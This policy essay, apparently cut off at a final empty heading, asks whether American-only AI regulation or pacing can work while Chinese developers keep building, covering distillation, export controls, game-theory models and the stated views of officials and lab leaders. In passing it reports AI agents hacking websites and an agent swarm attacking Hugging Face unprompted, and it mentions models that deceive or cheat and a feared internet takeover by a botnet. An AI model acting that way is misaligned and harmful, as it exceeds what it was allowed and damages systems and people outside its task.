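# Can American AI developers regulate AI for the rest of the world? The limits of national-only responses

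## Who builds advanced AI and who could set rules for it

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people in almost every country use them. Campaigners who want safer systems, or slower development of more capable ones, therefore mainly pressure American companies and the American government. Critics answer that developers in China, Russia, Japan and elsewhere would keep building AI regardless of what American companies did, so rules in one country alone would barely reduce the danger.

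On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay asked the AI industry for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, tied the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

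Political leaders in Washington responded the next day. According to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump played down the warnings and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". In the longer quotation in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, he accepts that companies may slow down if they want to, but objects to Congress forcing them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission.

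So none of the three denied that an American company could hold back. The two sides disagree about the value of unilateral restraint, a limit that one company or country accepts without any promise that others will do the same. Johnson's remark depends on the continuation claim, the assumption that Chinese developers would go on at much the same pace while American ones waited. He offered no evidence for it, but Amodei partly accepts it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if they slowed further.

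### How developers make a frontier model, and how it spreads

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Developers then train it further on worked examples, feedback and practice tasks, which turns it into an assistant that can write software or do research. A frontier developer is a company that trains models that are, at the time, the most capable in the world or close to it.

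Building advanced AI takes compute, data and researchers. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run a model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explained to Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that a model of that size is too large for a laptop or desktop and needs advanced chips in a data centre; American firms make almost all of those chips. The United States also has 74 per cent of the world's compute, a White House figure that Kumari takes from *Fortune*. The data consist of large amounts of text and code, plus examples and tasks for later training, which are expensive to produce well. Researchers find the methods, and a good method can reduce the hardware needed. Chinese laboratories,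 for instance, have reduced the computing power needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the words around it.

Some of these ingredients are much easier to regulate than others. Chips are physical objects that a few firms make, and officials can count them. Methods are harder to control because they cross borders in published papers and with engineers who change jobs.

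AI models spread in three ways. Most of the strongest ones reach the public through paid access, where the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models released from 9 to 18 November 2026 by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, all available only in this way.

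Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can run or change such an open-weight model, and McGuire says removing its safeguards is relatively easy. The developer cannot recall the model. Chinese companies rely on open release far more than the leading American ones do, and Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of last year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *Fortune* figures cited by Kumari.

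Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without the developer's consent through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A rival can do the same by sending a model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and training on the answers. The leading American companies forbid this in their terms of service, but they and the White House accuse Chinese firms of doing it on a huge scale. McGuire told Froman that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. This suggests distillation, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because text written by Claude is now widespread on the web and any developer who gathers web text will pick some up. McGuire also concedes that distillation reproduces only part of the training process, and the rest still requires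 compute.

Distillation is one of several advantages a follower has. It can also copy the leader's methods, buy data that has become cheaper, or steal outright. The term "drafting", from cycle racing, covers all of these. Drafting gives some reason to doubt the continuation claim, because followers may lose some of their advantage if the leader slows down, as a rider in a slipstream does when the rider in front eases off.

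### Which countries have frontier developers

The usual measure of AI capability is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. On version 5, published on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. The best Chinese model among the published results was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46. Developers in both countries have since released stronger or newer models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max a week later. The October figures are still the fairer comparison because they compare the two countries on the same day.

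Europe's best model on the index is Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Its score of 38 comes from an older version of the index, 4.3.2, and isn't comparable with the numbers above. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 45 on the old version and 32 on the new one. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists at least five Chinese open models above Large 4 on the old version, the best of them at 46. Artificial Analysis called Large 4 the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, so any Russian or Japanese model that the firm has tested ranks lower.

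The United States therefore has several developers at the top, China has several within reach of it, and Europe has one some way behind. It is harder to say how close the Chinese developers are, because the gap depends on the tests used. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests, the distance between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, but scored barely half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of very hard exam questions.

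### What regulating AI for the world could mean

An American developer can set rules for the users of its products, wherever they live, without a vote by any legislature. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to customers it has approved. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks.

A company's rule covers only that company's products, and sometimes only one of them. Cybersecurity results published by Tom's Hardware show this limit. On one end-to-end test of security work, GPT-6 Astra scored 0 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent, with a note that both models had declined some tasks. Both did respectably on the other two tests, so the safeguards probably explain more of those low scores than any lack of skill. Mistral's Large 4 scored 82 per cent on the end-to-end test, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Chinese model whose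 weights anyone can download, scored 79. OpenAI's own smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 78, and the American Grok 4.7 scored 74. A customer whom Astra refuses can therefore use another model, including an American one.

Unlike a company's terms, American law could bind people who never agreed to it. A law's power to bind people or conduct outside its country's territory is called extraterritorial reach. The main instrument so far is export controls, which forbid the sale of goods such as advanced chips to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. These controls limit a foreign developer's supplies but don't govern its conduct. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, the law applied and Moonshot got around it. If the controls had worked perfectly, Moonshot would have had less compute, but it would still have decided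 for itself which safety tests to run and whether to publish the weights.

The same goes for the stricter measures that McGuire proposed to Froman. He wants Washington to bar American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies, and to bar American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models. Those rules would bind the American side of each transaction, so they would not affect a user in Brazil who downloads Kimi K3 onto rented Chinese servers.

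The remaining route is for American companies or lawmakers to set an example that others copy because it works or because they would look bad without it. This happened quickly after Amodei's essay, in which he promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), though no law required it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would be agreeing on standards and speed limits for everyone. His complaint was mainly about that plan and the waiver from competition law that would go with it, so he shouldn't be counted as an opponent of inspection. Still, it shows that even a company in a friendly country can see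 an American example as American companies writing the rules for their competitors. And although OpenAI followed Anthropic's example within a day, that example gives nobody the power to make Moonshot do the same.

### Four aims that need different amounts of foreign help

People who call for "regulation of AI" want different things from it, and the objection about China does not touch all of them equally.

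Ensuring that products are safe is the most modest aim. A government can require every AI system sold in its territory to pass certain tests, much as it does for aircraft, and keep out products that fail. The United States already bars Chinese cars and routers on security grounds. A careless developer abroad does not make a well-tested American product worse. Some of Johnson's worry still applies, because testing takes time and money. Altman, who favours pacing, admits that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and monitoring have "significant costs". If they slowed American companies enough, a product safety rule would in effect limit the pace of AI development.

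Preventing misuse is harder, since a criminal or a terrorist will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox web browser, PYMNTS reported. Keeping such a model away from attackers helps until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Until then, defenders can find and repair the flaws; McGuire put the American lead at six to eight months. Lasting protection would need every developer that can build such a model to guard it.

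A single defector matters much more when the aim is to control the pace of development. If all but one of the developers near the frontier slow down, the remaining one will still reach the dangerous capability, only somewhat later than the fastest would have, and the others will feel strong pressure to speed up again. A reckless company several years behind the frontier would not undermine the slowdown for several years. Amodei's ranking of possible agreements between governments follows this logic. According to the Los Angeles Times, he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by joint testing before release, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and finally a general slowdown or pause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a coordinated slowdown is possible in theory but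 "highly unrealistic" as the world now stands.

Limits on military use depend most of all on foreign participation. A company can refuse to sell to an army, and a country can give up a weapon, but neither choice stops a rival from having that weapon, and the country that held back may be worse off. Governments accept such limits when they can verify that the other side is keeping to them. Amodei points to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. Kumari reports that, given the military stakes, Amodei thinks an agreement with China must either include strong verification or be narrow enough that breaking it would not give the violator an overwhelming military advantage.

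## The argument that restraint in one country would fail

Johnson and Amodei want different policies, but both worry that Chinese developers would keep working while American ones slowed down. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The reasoning behind the worry fits in four lines:

1. Several countries can build advanced AI.
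2. They want it for their own reasons, such as profit, military strength and national standing.
3. American restraint does not remove those reasons.
4. So American restraint changes who builds advanced AI, not whether anyone builds it.

The fourth line, the conclusion, leaves out timing. If it is true, people who never want such systems built gain nothing from American restraint. People who want pacing might still gain a lot, because two more years of safety work would be useful to them even if another country eventually built the systems. An opponent of pacing therefore also needs the continuation claim, which is about speed, though politicians rarely separate the two claims.

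### From the pause letter to the Trump administration

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Michael Richards (2023) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, on 6 April. He thought it "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would ignore a pause and use the time to gain a strategic advantage. He pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, a new chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu, and a declaration of cooperation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping that covered AI. These examples support the second premise, but they don't show that Chinese developers would have ignored a pause, as Richards assumed.

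He was open to regulation. He praised a risk framework from the American standards institute, NIST, and wanted the United States and its allies to write the rules, so that the technology would reflect democratic values. But the letter had asked every laboratory to stop, and he answered as if it had asked only American ones. He had some excuse, because an American company had built GPT-4 and few others were near it. A limit at that level would have stopped the Americans first and left Chinese companies free to catch up.

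AI companies were making the same argument. Robert Wright, in *Fear not the Chinese bots*, quotes a Microsoft executive who didn't believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had. That May, Altman told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, quotes the remark in an early 2025 essay on the race with China. Three years after his testimony, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

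By then the American government had taken up the argument. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him making the argument more briefly: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Bessent spoke four days before Amodei's essay appeared, and Bloomberg thought he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Johnson responded directly to the essay. He told reporters on 15 September that the country would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium, with serious consequences for the security of every American family, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

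President Trump summarized this argument as "Whoever wins AI, wins." But he also called the warnings about AI "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That is a separate argument that doesn't depend on assumptions about China, because if there is no danger, the United States has no reason to hold back even if every other country did.

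In Beijing, the suspicion fell on the United States. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A Chinese official could repeat the four lines with the countries swapped and cite Johnson and Bessent as evidence for the third.

### Compete harder, or bind everyone

Anyone who accepts the four lines has a reason to reject the United States holding back alone. That leaves two nearly opposite policies for the United States, which are trying to stay ahead and seeking an agreement that restrains China too. Choosing between them depends on beliefs beyond the four lines.

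The case for competing starts from the view that it matters who develops advanced AI first. Bessent told a congressional committee that it makes a difference whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Mateusz breaks this position into four claims: that some AI could give a state a decisive advantage over all others, that American dominance of that kind would be good, that the United States can build such a system soon enough, and that trying is still its best option once its rivals react. Supporters usually argue for the fourth claim and assume the other three.

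A more careful version of the argument holds that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. The most dangerous systems are still to come, and the leading country will want months to test them and to stop if something looks wrong. If it slows down now, its rivals will close the gap and it will have fewer months later, when they would be more useful. People who take the risk of catastrophe very seriously can hold this view. But it depends on the leader using those months for safety despite pressure from rivals and investors.

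Fear of Chinese progress is also a reason to seek an agreement. If Chinese work makes American restraint useless, the only restraint worth having is one that includes China, so the more firmly someone believes that China would continue, the more reason they have to want a treaty. Bessent's "China won't pause" is a prediction about what China would do if the United States stopped and asked for nothing back, so it doesn't count against a treaty. We can learn little from watching China compete about what it would do in exchange for an American pause. The Straits Times reported that Amodei asked for both common safety standards among democratic governments and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

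China may even have more to gain from a mutual pause. Scott Alexander argues in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that the country losing a race has the stronger incentive to stop it. That is plausible, but a pause would also preserve the American lead, and the commentators in Global Times saw the idea of a slowdown as an attempt to do that. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the calls for a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition", without offering or refusing to slow down.

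Whether an agreement is worth pursuing depends on its chance of success and the value of the alternatives, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American official rates a good future under American leadership at 100 points and a catastrophe at 0. She thinks a race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, which makes racing worth 80. If the United States holds back alone, she expects China to build the technology in less of a hurry, with a 10 per cent risk, but she values a good future under Chinese leadership at only 80 points, so holding back is worth 72. An agreement would cut the risk to 4 per cent and be worth 96. If she must stop American development to seek the agreement, and failure leaves her with 72, the attempt is better than racing only if its chance of success is above one in three.

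Small changes to these inputs overturn the result. If the risk in a race is 30 per cent rather than 20, racing is worth only 70, and holding back alone is better even with no chance of an agreement. Nobody can measure that risk to within ten percentage points. The threshold also assumes that America stops before China signs. If American companies carry on until then, a failed negotiation leaves the official with 80, the same as if she had never tried, so even a slim chance of success justifies the attempt. This ignores the effort and expense of negotiating, and the possibility that China would be less willing to sign while America was racing. America can therefore keep competing while it negotiates, until China agrees.

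Neither Johnson nor Trump has endorsed the second policy. Reuters reported that Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI, although he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The four lines cannot justify that position, because they concern only what happens when one country acts alone. A politician who also rejects binding everyone has to believe that no agreement would hold, that its drawbacks would be too great, or that the danger is small, as Trump has said it is.

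### The choice as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose the United States and China each hold back or go ahead without knowing the other's choice. The scores below are illustrative; higher is better, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

| What the two countries do | First set of payoffs | Second set of payoffs |
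|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one holds back | 0 for the country that holds back, 4 for the other | 0 for the country that holds back, 3 for the other |
| Both go ahead | 1 each | 1 each |

Under the first set of payoffs, going ahead is always better. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If China goes ahead, the United States gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. The same is true for China, so both go ahead and get 1, although both would get 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill doesn't solve it, because each side does better by cheating even when it is certain that the other will keep its word.

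Under the second set of payoffs, the right choice depends on how likely a country thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is *q*, holding back earns 4*q* on average, and going ahead earns 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above one half. A country that is 70 per cent sure its rival will hold back gets an average of 2.8 by holding back and 2.4 by going ahead. If it is only 30 per cent sure, it gets 1.2 by holding back and 1.6 by going ahead, so it should go ahead.

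The two games call for different agreements. In the first, a treaty must punish cheating. If verification reliably caught cheats, a two-point penalty would cut the reward for going ahead alone from 4 to 2, below the 3 for holding back. In the second, neither side wants to cheat if the other keeps its word, so a treaty mainly has to convince each side that the other will. Public statements therefore affect the outcome. When the Speaker of the House says that America cannot stop because China won't, he gives Chinese officials a reason to lower their own *q*. If *q* falls below one half on both sides, they race even though both would rather not.

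Much of the dispute is about which payoffs are right, and the most important is the payoff for going ahead while the other country waits. People who think winning brings lasting dominance rate it above a shared pause, while those who think the winner may lose control of what it has built rate it lower. Mateusz quotes an even darker view, that the contest is a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes. Going ahead alone would then be worth 0 as well, and a country could never do worse by holding back. On that view it hardly matters who builds the technology, and the fourth line of the argument loses most of its force.

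History offers only modest support for the belief in lasting dominance. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argues that most inventions never had a meaningful winner. Computers, for example, barely changed the balance of power between developed countries, all of which now have them. His main exception is nuclear weapons, where a short American monopoly helped end a world war before rivals caught up. Mateusz adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Believers reply that AI is different because a system that can do AI research would help build its successor, so a small lead could grow quickly. That could happen, but nobody yet knows how large the effect would be or how soon a rival could reproduce it, so there is no solid basis for choosing 4 over 3.

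### A race in which safety is a matter of degree

Real developers have more than two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams, each of which chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

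Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e* to it. The cut also makes its own system slightly more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a 1 in *n* chance. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

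With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, the safety level is one half, and so is the chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the two rivals mind each other's success half as much (*e* = 0.5), both choose complete safety and the risk disappears, even without a treaty or inspectors. So even if nobody can stop the race, reducing how much each side fears the other's victory could make it much less dangerous.

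When the teams can see each other's capabilities, which is closer to an industry with public rankings, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival takes 0.3 of full precautions, and one that is 0.6 ahead takes twice as much. This matches Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and it supports the careful case for competing. But in the model, this openness also raises the chance of disaster for the two bitter rivals above from one half to two thirds.

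The model covers a single race with a single winner, and every team in it understands that cutting corners makes disaster more likely. It doesn't describe a government that considers the danger a hoax. Such a government would see no benefit in precautions and would cut them regardless of its lead.

### Weak points in the premises

The first premise is true, but it groups very unequal countries together. According to Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and its advantage is growing. Several countries can build advanced AI, but far fewer could soon take the lead if American companies gave it up. This inequality also makes an agreement easier, because a treaty between two countries is simpler to negotiate than one among twenty.

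Bessent's own statements are hard to reconcile with his certainty. He told Congress that Chinese models "distill from the US models" and that AI runs on advanced chips, in which America has a substantial lead. Bloomberg reported that on the day he warned about losing the race, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models. If Chinese developers depend that heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, though only measurement could show by how much. They would probably still narrow the gap, because they could keep learning from models already released. Bessent can therefore consistently fear a smaller lead, but if he says China advances by copying, he can't also say that it would advance just as fast with less to copy.

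China pursues AI partly out of fear of the United States, and American restraint could weaken that motive. The second and third premises overlook this because they treat China's motives as independent of American behaviour. Some of them surely are, since Chinese companies want customers and the state wants growth. But according to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in September that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this was why it was so committed to leading. He doesn't speak for the government, but the reason he gave is a reaction to what he sees as an American ambition. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese leadership treated AI as one priority among many and seemed mostly interested in particular applications. If that is right, an American crash programme meant to win a race with China could instead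 start one, much as the American atomic bomb spurred the Soviet one.

Wright made a related objection in 2023. He wrote that people making the argument, which he called "Because China", overlooked how cautious China was. The Chinese government had just published AI rules much stricter than anything the United States or Europe was considering. This part of his objection is weaker now, because three years later Chinese companies were releasing models close to the American frontier, so strict rules had not kept them far behind. Wright had acknowledged that the rules might be meant to keep research under central control rather than to slow it.

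Wright's other objection has held up better. He argued that a country can also lose a rivalry by damaging itself. He thought China was less likely to conquer or strangle the United States than to watch and learn while AI threw American society into disorder. On this view, fear of China is a reason for caution at home. Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI's agents have since broken into several websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents. The Australian case also shows a limit to Wright's argument, because some of the damage crosses borders. His contrast between a chaotic America and a stable China fits lost jobs and poisoned politics, which stay mostly at home, better than it fits cyberattacks. Even a cautious America would still be exposed to attacks caused by careless developers elsewhere.

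The argument is also much stronger against a complete stop than against milder limits. Johnson said "China will overlap us" when opposing a moratorium, though TheWrap describes the television question he was answering as one about regulation. Yet his own side accepts some American rules without waiting for China to adopt them. Bessent told the same congressional committee, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Liability costs American companies money, and a Chinese laboratory that never faces an American court avoids that cost. If the United States can accept that disadvantage, the disagreement is over how much restraint it can adopt without losing its lead, and the claim that China won't pause doesn't resolve that question.

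### Whether anyone wants restraint in one country

Alexander objects more bluntly that the argument is aimed at a position almost nobody holds. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary conversation in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that would also bind China, and the opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be madness. Under the supporter's plan, the American and Chinese governments would first build the means to monitor each other's data centres, then agree on danger signs that would trigger a pause and safety conditions for ending it. The plan is also less drastic than a complete stop, because only the training of new models would slow and people could keep using existing ones.

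Alexander backs the charge with quotations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he calls the most famous supporter of a pause, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that none is at a disadvantage when it does. David Krueger, the main speaker at a round of protests, sets out a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then everyone else. The campaign group PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China must sign.

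PauseAI, the last of these sources, supports Alexander's case less than he suggests. He cites the group to show that hardly anyone asks one country to act first, but PauseAI (2024) did so in the October 2024 version of its proposal. It wrote that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now," and named the United States in particular. The next paragraph of the proposal is much closer to his description. It says that countries can't be expected to give up their competitive advantage for long if others don't follow, so a global pause is necessary. Taken as a whole, PauseAI's proposal was for a national pause at once, with a long one realistic only if other countries joined. Critics can fairly attack the request for a national pause, but not as if it were the whole plan.

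Congress can legislate only for the United States, so a moratorium it passed would be unilateral unless its text made it conditional on China's actions. This also helps Johnson's defence, because the danger of stopping alone is a relevant answer to questions about such a law. A law that took effect only once China had adopted a matching one would avoid his objection, and Krueger's conditional pause has the same design. PauseAI gave a more practical reason for starting in America, writing that the United States "is home to virtually all leading AI companies".

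## The argument that the United States should act first

PauseAI wanted to begin in the United States because the leading companies are there. People who favour American rules before an agreement with China, or without one, also think that a leading country can use some of its lead time to work on safety without falling behind, that domestic rules would produce the inspectors and standards an agreement would later need, and that a government which refuses limits at home can't credibly ask others to accept them.

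### What American rules could do on their own

A new capability does its first damage where it first appears, which for now is most likely to be at an American company. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. In the worst accident so far, in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computers at Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Chinese law could not have done anything about the Hugging Face attack, but American law might have, and Congress would not have needed Beijing's consent to act.

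This protection is temporary. McGuire estimates that it lasts six to eight months for each new capability, until a foreign developer reaches it. That time is still useful if American developers use it to find out what goes wrong and publish a fix, though foreign developers would then have to choose to adopt it.

Amodei is also the best-known supporter of using part of the American lead to work on safety. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive or cheat seriously, and studying their faults would have been like studying "the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can now study these faults directly in current models. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger,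 and that the United States could take this time without losing its lead.

Amodei makes that claim about a coordinated slowdown. A company that slows down alone loses customers to other American companies long before Chinese competition matters, whereas a law binds all American developers at once. His claim is therefore a better argument for legislation than for company promises. He is also proposing much less than a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and stronger protection against theft and distillation, which would protect the lead that he proposes to use for a slowdown.

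### Preparing for an agreement that may never come

Somebody has to know how to check an AI company before two governments can promise to check each other's. Amodei sees this as the main use of embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with them. Scott Alexander makes a similar case for hardware in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Safety campaigners want chips to carry tags that let governments track where the chips are and how their owners use them. The tags would help governments catch smugglers now and could help them monitor an international pause later, so the money would not be wasted if no pause came.

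China would also have existing rules to build on. Since 2023 its regulators have required a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and companies had registered 346 such services by March 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). But the Chinese rules also require models to respect "core socialist values", and officials who have spent three years checking for forbidden political content may not have learned to detect a model that hides its abilities, so the Chinese and American inspectorates would have different skills.

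Laiq, in *Want AI Regulation?*, prefers the reverse order, with a deal between the United States and China first and regulation afterwards. A deal would address the fear that American rules help only China. But the negotiators would have to define a dangerous model or an adequate test before either country had much practice in applying such definitions.

On credibility, Alexander points out that China has its own debate about whether it can pursue safety without losing to America. He suggests that if the United States took safety seriously, the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution might have more room to argue for it. Without such a signal, Global Times could easily present Amodei's essay as a way to protect the American lead, since Trump had rejected a slowdown and the only American limits on AI development already in force were the chip controls on China.

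Alexander says only that a signal might help, and others expect it to achieve nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, writes that China has "a consistent history of ignoring or avoiding the regulatory downsides" of trade agreements. The institute says Beijing takes the benefits and then uses its power to prevent enforcement, while other countries' courts apply the same treaties to their own firms. If China did the same with AI, it would praise American restraint without copying it.

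The United States would have reason to act first even if China never changed course. Fewer accidents at American companies and better use of the American lead would still be worthwhile. Inspectors would be somewhat less useful in that case, and setting a good example would have very little value.

### What the race is for

All of this assumes that the United States can give up some of its lead. Officials who see AI as a race they must win think every month of that lead matters. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that belief, starting with what the winner would supposedly gain. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race and describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

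Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which ended the space race. Weapons invented in one country have always spread to others with the means to build them, and software is easier to copy than a bomber. A lead in military AI would therefore bring a temporary advantage, followed by another round of competition. They can think of only three ways to make the advantage permanent: conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. If politicians mean this by winning, Arbel and Tokson write, the public should hear it and debate it.

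Arbel and Tokson also don't think that speed reliably widens the gap. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to work through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors shifted their effort to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's evidence of distillation by three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Anthropic's models.

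Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. Western countries have kept theirs for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, because those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can download. They consider AI different. That is right about methods but less convincing about the whole industry, since frontier developers train their models on chips made with those lithography machines. The American advantage in compute may therefore last for years, even if an advantage in ideas lasts only four months.

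The spread of AI knowledge from American developers to foreign ones both weakens and strengthens the case for the United States acting first. It shrinks the American lead, which leaves less room to slow down without being overtaken. But it also makes it easier for foreign developers to build on American work, and those who depend on that work would also slow down somewhat if American developers did.

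Arbel and Tokson also expect the economic gain from leading to be small. Customers switch between models according to price and convenience, and the top companies change places every month, so selling first doesn't give a company a lasting hold on the market. They still consider an American lead "worth having", but want the government to weigh it against other goals, as it does with medicines and cars. They count pacing and international agreements among the options that talk of a race has led people to overlook.

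### What regulation costs

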